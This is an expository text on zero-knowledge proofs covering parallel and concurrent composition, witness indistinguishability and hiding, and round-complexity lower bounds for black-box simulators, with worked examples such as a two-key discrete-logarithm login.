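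The round limits are close to the best possible. Four-round black-box zero-knowledge proofs exist for problems that researchers believe are outside BPP. One such problem is graph non-isomorphism, which asks whether two graphs differ by more than the names of their vertices. The verifier in its proof uses secret coins. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from secret to public coins keeps the number of rounds constant, so the converted proof can't be black-box zero-knowledge unless the problem is in BPP. This supports the early conjecture that secret coins matter for zero knowledge. If the number of rounds may grow, however slowly, public-coin protocols with black-box simulators exist for all of NP.

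### The parallel three-colouring protocol

The theorems don't rule out a simulator that uses the verifier's code, as Barak's method does. For this reason, Oded Goldreich in 2021 described the black-box theorem as weak evidence that the parallel three-colouring protocol isn't zero-knowledge, though he had never believed it was.

*Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) gives much stronger evidence. It proves that the parallel three-colouring protocol is not zero-knowledge with any kind of simulator, under two conditions. The first is that the learning with errors problem is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Roughly, this means that nobody can efficiently solve a large system of linear equations when each equation contains a small random error. The second is that the prover commits to a colour by encrypting it under a public key taken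 from a random string that both parties can see.

Their proof again uses a verifier that computes its challenge as h(α), but now h is its auxiliary input, so the simulator receives h as well. The simple hash functions of the black-box proof look random only to someone who sees a limited number of their values, and a simulator that reads the description of h might exploit that. The new proof therefore needs a stronger h, one for which no efficient algorithm that knows h can find an accepting conversation with challenge h(α) when the statement is false. Dwork, Naor, Reingold and Stockmeyer had noticed in 1999 that such a function would rule out zero knowledge. To decide whether x is true, we pick h at random, run the simulator on x and h, and accept x if the output is an accepting conversation with challenge h(α). The simulator must succeed if x is true, and the property of h prevents it from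 succeeding if x is false, so the problem would be in BPP.

A prover can also use such a function to compute the challenge itself and publish the whole conversation, without interacting with a verifier. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

The hard part was constructing h. Suppose a cheating prover commits to colourings with one faulty edge each. In every copy, 99 of the 100 possible challenges miss the fault. Over 1,380 copies the prover escapes on only about one in a million lists of edges, but there are 99¹³⁸⁰ such lists, which is more than 2,700 digits long. Earlier hash functions based on learning with errors could avoid only a small number of bad outputs. Holmgren and colleagues pass the output of such a hash function through an error-correcting code, which turns it into a longer string. They choose the code so that, whatever the prover has committed to, only polynomially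 many outputs lead to a bad list of edges, few enough for the earlier hash function to avoid. The proof identifies these outputs by decrypting the prover's commitments, so it requires commitments made by encryption, though the cheating verifier doesn't need the decryption key.

The verifier gains a conversation that no efficient algorithm could have produced for a graph without a three-colouring, and it can show this conversation to other people as evidence that the graph has one. A zero-knowledge proof shouldn't provide such evidence, even though nothing in this argument lets the verifier recover the colouring. This may be acceptable to a user who only wants to hide the witness, but not to one who needs to be able to deny having given a proof.

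The result also applies to all the general-purpose public-coin zero-knowledge proofs for NP that Holmgren and colleagues knew of, provided those proofs use the same kind of commitment. Work from 2017 and 2018 had reached broader conclusions, but from assumptions that were much stronger or poorly understood. Two papers in 2019 used standard assumptions but covered only certain protocols, such as Manuel Blum's proof that a graph contains a cycle through every vertex. In each copy of Blum's protocol, at most one challenge lets a cheating prover go undetected, so for any number of parallel copies, at most one list of challenges lets the prover go undetected in all of them.

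Two gaps remain. The first is that a specially designed commitment scheme might still make the parallel three-colouring protocol zero-knowledge. Goldreich points out that the original conjecture never specified the scheme, and he leaves a weaker version of the conjecture as an open challenge. The second gap concerns the number of copies. The basic theorem uses m·λ copies, where m is the number of edges and λ is the security parameter, which gives 12,800 copies for 100 edges and λ = 128. Stronger forms of the assumption reduce the factor λ to a small power of its logarithm, but the protocol might still be both sound and zero-knowledge at a few growth rates for the number of copies. Closing this gap completely would be hard, because it would also prove that finding an input that makes a logical circuit output 1 takes exponential time.

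### Making the verifier commit first

A cheating verifier in the parallel protocol can base its edges on the prover's commitments. Goldreich and Kahan prevent this by making the verifier commit to its edges first. Their protocol has five rounds:

1. The prover sends a message that sets up the verifier's commitment scheme.
2. The verifier picks an edge for each copy and commits to the whole list.
3. The prover commits to a freshly shuffled colouring for each copy.
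4. The verifier opens its list of edges.
5. The prover checks the opening. If it is valid, the prover opens the colours at the ends of every listed edge. If not, it stops.

Because the protocol is a proof, it must be sound even against a prover that could break an ordinary commitment, read the edges in round 2 and colour the graph to suit them. The verifier's commitment must therefore hide the list perfectly, so it can be binding only against efficient verifiers. Goldreich and Kahan construct it from claw-free functions. These are pairs f₀ and f₁ whose outputs have the same distribution, but no efficient algorithm can find inputs a and b with f₀(a) = f₁(b). To commit to a bit v, the verifier sends f_v(s) for a random s. The output reveals nothing about v, and the verifier could open it both ways only by finding such an a and b. Claw-free functions exist if factoring or computing discrete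 logarithms is hard.

The simulator now needs only two passes in the simplest case. In the first pass, it commits to dummy colours, and the verifier opens its list of edges. The simulator then rewinds to just after the verifier's commitment. In the second pass, it commits to two different random colours at the ends of each listed edge. The verifier's commitment binds it to the same list, so the simulator can open those colours and finish. The protocol doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, since it has more than three rounds and the verifier keeps its list secret until round 4.

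A verifier that sometimes refuses to open its list makes the simulation harder. If it refuses in the first pass, the simulator stops, as the real prover would. If it opens the list, the simulator repeats the second pass until the verifier opens it again. Let q be the probability that the verifier opens its list after the dummy commitments, and p the probability that it does so after the commitments used in the second pass. The expected number of repetitions is q/p. Because the commitments hide their contents, q and p differ only negligibly, but their ratio can be enormous. If q = 2⁻⁵⁰ and p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the simulator reaches the second pass with probability only 2⁻⁵⁰, but then needs 2¹⁰⁰ repetitions on average, so the expected number over all runs is 2⁵⁰.

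Goldreich and Kahan solve this by having the simulator estimate q before it starts the second pass. It repeats the first pass until the verifier has opened its list a fixed number of times, then limits its repetitions of the second pass to a polynomial divided by the estimate. These repetitions may still take very long, but they are needed only with probability q, so the expected running time is polynomial. Goldreich and Kahan did not know whether a simulator with a strict time limit could do the same.

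The protocol reduces the number of rounds but not the amount of data. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, Goldreich and Kahan use 2nm copies, which gives a soundness error below e⁻ⁿ. A graph with 40 vertices and 100 edges needs 8,000 copies, so a single message contains 320,000 commitments to colours. Feige and Shamir's four-round argument works for every NP statement and needs only one-way functions, but it guarantees soundness only against efficient provers. No black-box zero-knowledge argument for all of NP can have fewer than four rounds unless NP is contained in BPP.

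These copies all belong to one prover, which stops all of them if the verifier's opening is invalid. With independent provers, a verifier can refuse to give a valid opening in some sessions and continue in others, and the simulator has to reproduce every such pattern. Constant-round protocols that remain zero knowledge in this setting exist for all of NP, provided that all sessions move through the rounds together.

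### Public-coin protocols with more rounds

All the known constant-round protocols with black-box simulators that remain zero-knowledge in parallel have a verifier that keeps secrets. A designer may prefer a public-coin verifier, which is simpler and allows the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, and may accept extra rounds to get it. This works for a single session, since the sequential three-colouring protocol is public-coin and has a black-box simulator. But Pass, Tseng and Wikström (2011), in *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, proved that only problems in BPP have public-coin black-box protocols that remain zero-knowledge for every polynomial number of parallel sessions, however many rounds the protocols use. The theorem covers arguments as well as proofs.

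Goldreich and Krawczyk's method fails here because the cheating prover has to guess which of the simulator's messages matter, and over many rounds it will almost never be right. Pass and colleagues replace the guessing with test runs. Their cheating prover interacts with one real verifier while privately running the simulator against m imaginary sessions, and it places the real verifier in one of these sessions at random. Before forwarding a message to the real verifier, the prover continues the simulation many times with made-up replies to see whether the message is likely to stay in the simulator's final output. After forwarding the message, the prover reruns the simulator with new replies in the imaginary sessions until the message does stay in the output.

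The prover can't choose the real verifier's replies this way, so the real session differs slightly from the others. A lemma that Ran Raz developed to study parallel repetition of two-prover games shows that the difference is small for a randomly chosen session if m is large enough. The simulator then succeeds in the real session too, and the prover convinces the verifier of a false statement.

The proof gives a lower bound of about √m rounds for m parallel sessions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, or about 100 rounds for 10,000 sessions. Pass and colleagues use one-way functions to construct a public-coin black-box zero-knowledge proof for every NP statement, provided the designer knows a limit m on the number of sessions in advance. Their protocol uses on the order of m³ rounds, about a million for 100 sessions, and remains zero-knowledge even if the verifier interleaves those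 sessions arbitrarily.

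## Settling for a weaker guarantee: witness indistinguishability and witness hiding

A designer who can't add more rounds can keep the three-round parallel protocol and settle for a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge. When Alice logs in to a server, she mainly needs to keep her secret from anyone who might use it to impersonate her. Rosen observes that zero knowledge seems much stronger than this requirement, because it also prevents the server from gaining any other new ability.

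Feige and Shamir proposed two weaker guarantees. A protocol is witness indistinguishable if the verifier can't tell which of several witnesses the prover used. It is witness hiding if taking part doesn't help the verifier compute a witness.

### Which witness did the prover use?

A graph may have several three-colourings that differ by more than the names of the colours. Let View(x, w, z) be what a verifier V\* sees when it starts with auxiliary input z and the prover uses witness w. The protocol is witness indistinguishable if, for every efficient V\* and every efficient test D, the gap

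| Pr[ D(View(x, w₁, z)) = 1 ] − Pr[ D(View(x, w₂, z)) = 1 ] |

is negligible for all true statements x, all witnesses w₁ and w₂ for x, and all z. This definition has no simulator. Since z can contain both witnesses, the guarantee holds even against a verifier who knows them.

Every zero-knowledge protocol is witness indistinguishable. The simulator receives x and z but no witness, so its output doesn't depend on which witness the prover holds. If no test can distinguish the simulation from a real session with advantage greater than ε, then none can distinguish a session using w₁ from one using w₂ with advantage greater than 2ε. A single copy of the three-colouring protocol is therefore witness indistinguishable.

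### Why overlapping sessions do no harm

Suppose one adversary controls all the verifiers in k sessions and can interleave the sessions in any order. The statements and protocols may differ between sessions, but the protocols must come from a fixed, finite collection. The provers use either a first list of witnesses or a second list, and the question is whether the adversary can tell which.

The proof is another hybrid argument. In hybrid Hᵢ, the first i provers use witnesses from the second list and the others use witnesses from the first. As in the sequential case, a test that distinguishes H₀ from Hₖ also distinguishes some neighbouring pair, Hᵢ₋₁ and Hᵢ, which differ only in the witness for session i. We can then build a verifier V′ for that single session. V′ interacts with the real prover in session i and runs all the other provers itself, using witnesses supplied in its auxiliary input.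 It can reproduce any schedule this way, so it breaks witness indistinguishability in a single session.

The same argument fails for zero knowledge because some hybrids would contain simulated sessions. Simulating a session means rewinding the verifier, which also undoes its progress in every other open session. For witness indistinguishability, each hybrid consists entirely of real sessions with real witnesses, so the argument requires no rewinding. V′ can hold the witnesses because it exists only in the security proof, whereas a simulator must work without them.

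The argument requires efficient provers because V′ must be able to run the other provers. Birrell and Vadhan point out that the known results on composing witness-indistinguishable proofs depend on this requirement. The three-colouring prover is efficient when given a colouring.

Therefore, 1,380 parallel copies of the three-colouring protocol are witness indistinguishable, and so are a million such proofs running concurrently. As with sequential sessions, the bound on the verifier's advantage grows in proportion to the number of copies. Feige and Shamir conclude that, if one-way functions exist, every NP statement has a constant-round witness-indistinguishable proof.

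### What can still leak

If a statement has only one witness, such as a discrete logarithm, witness indistinguishability guarantees nothing. The prover could send the witness outright and the protocol would still be witness indistinguishable, because there is no second witness to compare it with.

Even when a statement has several witnesses, a witness-indistinguishable protocol may reveal any information that is the same for every witness. In Birrell and Vadhan's key-exchange example, every witness leads to the same shared key, so the prover could announce that key. Feige and Shamir left open whether their protocols hide individual bits of a witness.

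Witness hiding addresses the danger to Alice more directly. The definition assumes that a generator picks the statement and its witness at random. It requires that V\* be at most negligibly more likely to output a witness after the session than an efficient algorithm that can use V\* and the generator but has no access to the prover. If the generator produces statements whose witnesses are hard to find, V\* almost never obtains one.

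Witness hiding protects only complete witnesses, and only on average, so a prover could reveal its witness on a negligible fraction of statements. The verifier may also keep evidence that the session took place, which Feige and Shamir consider an advantage in some applications. A digital signature, for example, can hide the signing key but can't be zero-knowledge, because anyone could then forge one by simulating it.

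A witness-hiding protocol may not remain witness hiding when run in parallel. For example, Feige and Shamir's discrete-logarithm protocol reveals its witness when two sessions run in parallel. Feige and Shamir therefore first prove that all the sessions together are witness indistinguishable, then deduce from this that the sessions hide the witness.

### Proving one statement or another

The deduction requires two independent witnesses, meaning that knowing one doesn't help anyone compute the other. Few natural problems come with such a pair, but a designer can create one by having the prover generate two statements x₀ and x₁ with their witnesses, discard one of the witnesses at random, and prove "x₀ or x₁ is true". A witness for either statement is a witness for the combined one. The combined statement is in NP, so the three-colouring protocol can prove it.

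Suppose that, after any number of overlapping sessions, V\* outputs a witness for x₀ or x₁ with probability p. We could then use V\* to find a witness for a hard statement x without a prover. We generate another statement x′ with a witness w′, put x and x′ in random order, and play the prover in every session using w′. V\* outputs a witness for one of them with probability about p. By witness indistinguishability, its output hardly depends on which witness we use, so at least half of its successes give a witness for x. We therefore find a witness for x with probability about p/2, and since x is hard, p must be negligible.

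### Logging in with two keys

Alice can use this method to log in. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers modulo p repeat after q steps, where q is also prime. Alice picks two secret exponents s₀ and s₁, publishes y₀ = g^s₀ and y₁ = g^s₁, and destroys one of the exponents at random. To log in, she proves that she knows s₀ or s₁.

Discrete logarithms allow a three-round protocol without a translation into graphs. Alice can prepare a valid answer for the missing key if she picks its challenge herself, which she can do because the server controls only the sum of the two challenges.

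Take p = 23, g = 2 and q = 11, with s₀ = 3 and s₁ = 7, so y₀ = 8 and y₁ = 13. Suppose Alice kept s₀. All exponents are modulo 11.

1. Alice picks a random r = 5. For the missing key she picks a random challenge c₁ = 4 and answer z₁ = 8. She sends a₀ = g^r = 9 and a₁ = g^z₁ / y₁^c₁ = 4.
2. The server sends a random challenge c = 9.
3. Alice computes c₀ = c − c₁ = 5 and z₀ = r + c₀s₀ = 9, and sends both challenges and both answers.

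The server checks that c₀ + c₁ = c and that g^z equals a·y^c for each key. In this example both sides equal 6 for the first key and 3 for the second.

If Alice had kept s₁ instead, she could have produced the same messages by choosing c₀ = 5, z₀ = 9 and r = 2. Under either key, exactly one set of random choices produces each conversation, so the messages the server receives have the same distribution. The gap ε is therefore zero for any number of overlapping sessions.

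Suppose that Mallory has finished her sessions with Alice and can log in as Alice with probability δ. We run Mallory, rewind her to just after her first message, and send another challenge. If she answers both times, at least one of the two partial challenges has changed. Dividing the change in that key's answer by the change in its challenge gives the secret exponent. In the example, if c = 2 in the second run, then c₀ becomes 9 and z₀ becomes 10, so s₀ = (9 − 10)/(5 − 9) = 3 modulo 11.

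For realistic key sizes, this yields one of the exponents with probability about δ². Half the time it is the one Alice destroyed, so we have computed a discrete logarithm that nobody knew. If Alice had published only one key, we might have recovered only the exponent we needed to play her part.

This argument depends on rewinding Mallory after Alice's sessions have ended. If Mallory were still relaying messages from Alice, rewinding Mallory would mean rewinding Alice too. The scheme protects Alice's secret but doesn't stop a live relay.

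Some schemes have independent witnesses from the start. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, bases identification on the difficulty of factoring. The prover's secret is a square root modulo a product of two large primes. If a verifier could compute a root after the sessions, that root and the prover's would together reveal the primes at least half the time, as in the square-root example from Goldwasser and colleagues. The original security proof for the parallel version needed a detailed number-theoretic analysis, but Feige and Shamir obtain the result as a special case of their general theorem.

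### Giving the simulator its own witness

The "one statement or another" technique can also restore zero knowledge. The designer adds a second statement for which the simulator has a witness but the real prover does not. The verifier can't tell that the simulator used the second witness, because the proof is witness indistinguishable. Barak's non-black-box protocol uses this technique.

Uriel Feige, Dror Lapidot and Adi Shamir applied witness indistinguishability to one-message proofs where both parties can see a common random string r. The prover shows that "the statement is true, or r is an output of the generator G", where G stretches n random bits into 2n bits that look random. At most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings are outputs of G, so if r is truly random, the second half is false except with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The simulator may choose r, so it picks a seed s, sets r = G(s) and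 uses s as its witness.

The same seed can be used for any number of proofs, and the simulator never rewinds any party. The earliest one-message zero-knowledge systems could stop being zero-knowledge when more than about log n provers shared a string. Feige and Shamir proved that efficient provers can use the same string for any polynomial number of witness-indistinguishable one-message proofs.

They used this to build a signature scheme with two keys. Alice publishes commitments to the keys of two pseudorandom functions. To sign a message, she applies both functions to it and adds a witness-indistinguishable proof that at least one result is correct. She can sign any polynomial number of messages without keeping a record of earlier ones.

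### Proofs whose simulator nobody can rule out

Barak, Ong and Vadhan (2005), in *Derandomization in Cryptography*, removed the common string from witness-indistinguishable proofs. Under suitable assumptions, every NP statement has such a proof with one message, no setup and no soundness error. Goldreich and Oren's limits rule out zero-knowledge proofs of this kind, except for problems in BPP.

*Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) defines a relaxation that recovers much of what zero knowledge would provide. A formula is satisfiable if some input makes it true. For each security level n, the construction uses an unsatisfiable formula ψₙ for which every proof that it is unsatisfiable from the standard axioms of mathematics is longer than any polynomial in n. To prove that a formula φ is satisfiable, the prover sends a one-message witness-indistinguishable proof that φ or ψₙ is satisfiable.

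The verifier never accepts a false statement, because ψₙ is never satisfiable. If ψₙ did have a satisfying input, a simulator could use it as a witness. So a proof that no simulator exists would also show that ψₙ is unsatisfiable, and no short proof of that exists. Ilango calls the protocol effectively zero-knowledge because, although it has no simulator, no short proof from the chosen axioms can show this.

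This has practical consequences for falsifiable security properties, where a test can check whether a given attacker breaks the property. Suppose the axioms give a short proof that any protocol with a simulator has such a property, and an attacker breaks it in Ilango's protocol. Running the test would demonstrate the break, which together with the first proof would give a short proof that the protocol has no simulator. No such short proof can exist, so neither can the attacker. Ilango uses this argument to obtain the first one-message witness-hiding proofs without setup in which the prover and verifier are ordinary efficient programs.

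The construction uses one-message witness-indistinguishable proofs and assumes that no logical system is optimal. Roughly, this means that for every system, some other system has much shorter proofs that certain formulas are unsatisfiable. The result on falsifiable properties also assumes that efficient randomised algorithms can be made deterministic.

Ilango's theorem on falsifiable properties extends to many proofs together, though Ilango doesn't state this as a separate theorem. In the test for witness hiding, an attacker sees k proofs and tries to compute a witness for one of the statements. If a simulator existed, it could produce the proofs one at a time, and the usual hybrid argument would limit the attacker's extra advantage to about k times the single-proof gap. Hiding witnesses across k proofs is therefore a falsifiable property of zero knowledge, and some prover of Ilango's type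 has it. The order of the sessions hardly matters, since the verifier sends no messages.

The choice of prover may depend on the property, and under a standard assumption no single prover has every property. A verifier can always forward a proof to somebody else, which simulation would rule out. Ilango conjectures that one explicit prover has every natural property that doesn't involve forwarding. That prover's ψₙ encodes the claim that a slightly stronger version of the standard axioms has a contradiction of length at most n.

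*A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs* (Krajíček, 2026) gives a simpler account and identifies a drawback. A verifier that reasons from the chosen axioms can't prove that every ψₙ is unsatisfiable, so it has to take soundness on trust. If it adopts the unsatisfiability claim as a new axiom, the protocol is no longer zero-knowledge relative to the enlarged system. Properties already derived from the old axioms remain true, since they are facts about what attackers can compute, but the enlarged system can't be used to derive more. Krajíček also shows how a shared random string, the kind of setup Ilango removed, could replace the fixed formulas and give zero knowledge in the usual sense, under a conjecture about hard generators.

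Another relaxation keeps the simulator but allows it a non-negligible error. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) defines one-message proofs with separate limits on the completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge errors, none of which has to be negligible. The hybrid bound adds up the zero-knowledge errors of the individual proofs, so if that error is fixed, the bound guarantees nothing after enough proofs, even when each proof has a fresh common string.

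## When the verifier chooses the schedule: lower bounds on rounds

Goldreich later proved that his five-round protocol with Kahan stays zero-knowledge when independent provers run it in lockstep. But on the internet, sessions start and stall at different times. Dwork, Naor and Sahai studied this setting in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (1998), and Uriel Feige had considered it earlier.

In their concurrent setting, the provers don't coordinate, and one efficient adversary V\* plays all the verifiers. With each message, V\* also chooses which session and step come next. A protocol is concurrent zero-knowledge if for every such V\* there is an efficient simulator whose output no efficient test can distinguish from what V\* sees in all the sessions together. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, Dwork and Sahai point out that it makes no difference whether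 one prover runs all the sessions or many provers share them, because honest provers would send the same messages either way.

The number of sessions may be any polynomial in the security parameter n, and the simulator has to write out all of them, so no single time limit could work for every adversary. The black-box definition therefore allows a separate simulator for each polynomial limit q on the number of sessions, and that simulator's running time may grow polynomially with q.

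### A schedule that doubles the work at every level

Dwork, Naor and Sahai found a schedule that defeats the usual simulator. We can see how it works with a four-round version of Goldreich and Kahan's protocol that leaves out the set-up message. In each session, the verifier commits to edges and the prover to colours. With three sessions, the schedule is:

| Step | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
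|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | commit to edges, then colours | | |
| 2 | | commit to edges, then colours | |
| 3 | | | commit to edges, then colours |
| 4 | | | open edges, then colours |
| 5 | | open edges, then colours | |
| 6 | open edges, then colours | | |

V\* computes its edges in each session by hashing all earlier messages, so changing any earlier message changes the edges. It also stops all sessions as soon as a prover fails to convince it in one. The honest prover always convinces it, so the simulator must produce a transcript in which every session succeeds.

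As in a single session, the simulator learns the verifier's edges, then rewinds to change the colour commitments. In the nested schedule this goes as follows:

1. Session 3 has nothing inside it, so it takes two runs, one to learn the edges and one to use them.
2. V\* opens its edges in session 2 only after session 3 has succeeded. Once we have them, we rewind to step 2 and send new colour commitments. This changes the edges in session 3, which needs another two runs. The total is now four.
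3. The same thing happens when we rewind session 1. Both runs of session 2 have to be repeated, and with them all the runs of session 3, which brings the total to eight.

With m nested sessions, the innermost session is run W(m) times, where W(1) = 2 and W(m) = 2·W(m − 1), so W(m) = 2ᵐ. Ten nested sessions need 1,024 runs, and 40 need about 1.1 × 10¹². At a million runs a second, ten sessions take about a millisecond, 40 take almost 13 days, and 60 take about 36,500 years.

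These figures apply to one particular simulator. They don't show that V\* learns the colouring, or that a better simulator would also take this long.

### Four rounds, then seven

In *Lower Bounds for Zero Knowledge on the Internet* (2018, first presented in 1998), Kilian, Petrank and Rackoff prove that if a problem has a four-round proof or argument with a black-box simulator for concurrent sessions, the problem is in BPP. They had initially expected that any protocol that stays zero-knowledge in parallel would also stay zero-knowledge when sessions are interleaved. The theorem requires that the honest prover always succeeds, but it allows a soundness error of any constant below 1, such as 1/2. Feige and Shamir's four-round argument for NP, which can be repeated in parallel, is therefore not black-box concurrent zero-knowledge unless NP is contained in BPP.

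Kilian and colleagues replace each session in the nested schedule with a block of parallel copies and represent the simulator's work as a tree. Each vertex represents a session and one choice of the prover's first reply, and the vertices below it are the sessions that start after that reply. When the simulator rewinds and tries a different reply, it creates a sibling of the original vertex.

To get the verifier's second message at a vertex, the simulator must first complete all the sessions nested inside it. If it did this for at least two siblings everywhere, the tree would double at each level. A polynomial-time simulator doesn't have time for that, so it must complete some session in which it got the second message for only one reply. A prover who can't rewind could have sent the same messages in that session. A cheating prover can therefore run the simulator in private and have a real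 verifier play the verifier's role in that session.

The position is hard to find because the simulator may leave many sessions unfinished. The cheating prover chooses a position at random, favoring outer sessions, and watches the simulation. Until it has answered the real verifier's first message, it can abandon the simulation and start another, as it does in nearly every attempt. But the choice of probabilities makes success more likely than getting stuck after that answer, so by trying repeatedly the prover convinces the verifier of a false statement with probability at least 2/3.

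If the soundness error is negligible, much simpler reasoning is enough, because any noticeable chance of cheating contradicts soundness. Parallel repetition always makes the soundness error of a proof negligible, so Kilian and colleagues can extend their theorem to five-round proofs. They can't extend it to five-round arguments, because parallel repetition may not reduce the soundness error of an argument.

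Rosen's *A Note on the Round-Complexity of Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (2000) extended the impossibility to seven rounds, for proofs and arguments with negligible soundness error. The result covers Goldreich and Kahan's protocol and a six-round perfect zero-knowledge argument for NP. Its proof uses a more elaborate schedule, which splits m sessions into a leading group of m/log m, a small batch of m/log m, and a large batch of the rest. The leading group exchanges its first messages, the small batch runs from start to finish, the leading group exchanges more messages, the large batch runs, and the leading group finishes. The sessions within each batch follow the same pattern recursively.

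The simulator has to rewind every session in the leading group across one of the two batches. If it rewinds even one session across the large batch, it has to simulate that batch twice. If it rewinds all of them across the small batch, it has to simulate the small batch once for each session in the group. The work therefore satisfies

W(m) ≥ min{ (m/log m)·W(m/log m), 2·W(m − 2m/log m) }.

With 1,024 sessions and logarithms to base 2, the simulator must either simulate about 820 sessions twice or about 102 sessions 102 times. It faces a similar choice inside each batch, and the total work grows faster than any polynomial.

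The same method rules out the nine-round version of a protocol by Ransom Richardson and Joe Kilian. Theirs was the first protocol to achieve concurrent zero knowledge for all of NP without timing or set-up assumptions, but their proof needs the number of rounds to grow with n.

### Making the verifier refuse to answer

These results still allowed a protocol with, say, 20 rounds. In *Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge Requires Ω̃(log n) Rounds*, Canetti, Kilian and colleagues (2001) ruled out every constant number of rounds by proving that a black-box concurrent zero-knowledge protocol for a problem outside BPP needs at least on the order of log n / log log n rounds.

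Longer protocols are harder to rule out because the simulator can choose where to rewind. Suppose that each session has k gaps between its exchanges, and that we extend the nested schedule by putting an equal share of the remaining sessions in each gap. A simulator that needs to rewind each session only once can do so across a single gap, which repeats just 1/k of the nested sessions. Its work is

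W(m) = (k + 1)·W((m − 1)/k),

which grows only polynomially. With k = 2 and a thousand sessions, the result is on the order of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, whereas the original nested schedule would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Canetti and colleagues make rewinding expensive again by having the verifier refuse at random. Each time a session reaches one of the verifier's messages, the verifier answers with probability p = n^(−1/(2k)) and otherwise aborts that session. A real prover simply stops the session and continues with the others. A simulator that wants a second answer has to try about 1/p times, and each attempt requires a new simulation of the sessions in the gap. There are about logₖ n levels of nesting, so the work is roughly

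(1/p)^(logₖ n) = n^(log n / (2k log k)).

This estimate grows faster than any polynomial as long as k log k grows more slowly than log n, or equivalently, k grows more slowly than log n / log log n. If n = 2²⁰ and k = 2, the verifier answers one message in 32 and the estimate is 2¹⁰⁰. If k = 20, it answers about seven messages in ten and the estimate is about 5.

The verifier can't refuse much more often than this. It may refuse at k points in a session, so a session reaches the end with probability pᵏ = 1/√n. If each position in the schedule held only one session, most positions would contain an aborted session, which the simulator could avoid rewinding. Canetti and colleagues therefore put a block of n sessions at each position. With n = 10,000, about 100 sessions in each block reach the end. If the verifier accepts fewer than √n/4 sessions (here, 25) in a completed block, it halts the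 whole interaction.

### The recursive schedule

Rosen's thesis gives the proof in detail. It treats a protocol of 2k rounds as k + 1 exchanges by adding a fixed opening message and a closing acknowledgement. In each exchange the verifier sends a message and the prover replies. The last verifier message gives its verdict. The schedule contains n² sessions:

1. The n sessions in the outermost block carry out their first exchange, one session after another.
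2. A batch containing 1/k of the remaining sessions runs from start to finish, arranged by these same rules.
3. The outermost block carries out its next exchange, then another batch runs. This continues until all k batches have run.
4. The outermost block carries out its last exchange.

The sessions in a batch of n or fewer run one after another. There are n blocks in total, and they form nine levels when k = 2 and n = 1,000.

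V\* takes its random choices from two hash functions, g and h. It generates the honest verifier's coins for a session by applying h to the session's position in its block and the entire conversation before the block began. It decides whether to refuse a message by applying g to the session's position and the conversation up to the end of the block's previous exchange.

The timing of these inputs forces the simulator to repeat work. Suppose V\* refuses a message just after a batch has finished. To get another decision from g, the simulator must change something from before the batch began. But this also changes the input to h for every session in the batch, so they all get new coins and the simulator must restart them.

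### From a fast simulator to a decision procedure

Suppose a black-box simulator S can handle this schedule in at most nᶜ steps, for some constant c. We use S to decide whether a statement x is true, much as in the three-round case. We choose g and h at random, run S on x, and play V\* ourselves. We accept x if S produces a complete transcript in which every block contains at least √n/4 accepted sessions.

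If x is true, a conversation with the real prover fails this test with only negligible probability, so the simulated conversation must pass almost as often. Even if a test can distinguish S's output from a real conversation with advantage 1/4, our procedure accepts x with probability at least 2/3.

Suppose that x is false and S still passes with noticeable probability. For each block, count the different histories that S presents to g when it asks for the block's messages. Each new history requires S to simulate a batch again. If every completed block had more than k^(c+1) histories, the total work over the logₖ n levels would be at least about

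(k^(c+1))^(logₖ n) = n^(c+1).

S has time for only nᶜ steps, so at least one completed block has no more than k^(c+1) histories.

In any session of that block, V\* answers each history with probability only n^(−1/(2k)). When k grows more slowly than log n / log log n, this probability shrinks much faster than k^(c+1) grows. So if a session reaches the end, there is a good chance that V\* refused all its other histories. Since at least √n/4 sessions in the block reach the end, this almost certainly happens in at least one of them. In that session, V\* answered only one version of each of the prover's messages.

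A cheating prover can exploit such a session. It guesses which block and session to use, then runs S in private. It computes the replies in all the other sessions itself. In the chosen session, it uses g to decide whether to refuse, and forwards the remaining messages to a real verifier. If the guess is right, it never has to send the real verifier two versions of the same message, so the verifier accepts.

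S opens at most nᶜ blocks with n sessions each, so the guess is right with probability at least 1/n^(c+1). The real verifier would then accept a false statement with noticeable probability, which contradicts the negligible soundness error. Therefore S almost never passes when x is false, so our procedure decides the problem correctly and the problem is in BPP. The cheating prover is efficient, so the theorem covers arguments as well as proofs.

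### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem rules out only black-box simulators. It doesn't provide an attack that recovers the witness. A simulator that could read the code of V\* would find g and h and could work out in advance which messages V\* would refuse, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Barak built a constant-round protocol whose simulator uses the verifier's code. The protocol handles any polynomial number of sessions in n, but the designer must fix that polynomial in advance.

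Fixing a limit on the number of sessions doesn't help a black-box simulator, since the schedule in the proof has n² sessions and Rosen notes that the result holds even when the number of sessions equals the security parameter. But the theorem doesn't apply if the number of sessions stays constant as n grows. Simulating ten sessions in the original nested schedule takes only 1,024 runs, and simulating log₂ n nested sessions takes only n runs.

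All these lower bounds also hold when the verifiers can't change the schedule during the sessions, because they use a schedule that everyone, including the simulator, knows in advance. To escape them, a system has to prevent the harmful nesting itself. Dwork, Naor and Sahai do this with timing assumptions, which limit how far one session can fall behind another.

Trusted setup can remove the need for rewinding. In a model that Dwork and Sahai describe, a trusted centre gives each verifier the key pair for its commitments. The simulator plays the centre, so it knows the decryption key and can read the committed edges immediately. Without setup or some other special advantage, a simulator that never rewinds could replace the prover, so it can exist only for problems in BPP.

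The logarithmic bound depends on verifiers that sometimes refuse to answer. If they never refuse, the best lower bound in Rosen's 2003 thesis is still the one that rules out seven rounds. Rosen left open exactly how many rounds are needed in that case, and knew of no protocol that could use fewer rounds by assuming that verifiers always answer.

The bound is also asymptotic. With base-2 logarithms, log n / log log n is about 3 for n = 1,000 and 4.6 for n = 1,000,000, but the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so a designer can't use it to work out how many rounds a particular system needs. Rosen's thesis shows that the bound is nearly tight, since slightly more than log n rounds are enough for every NP statement if perfectly hiding commitments exist.

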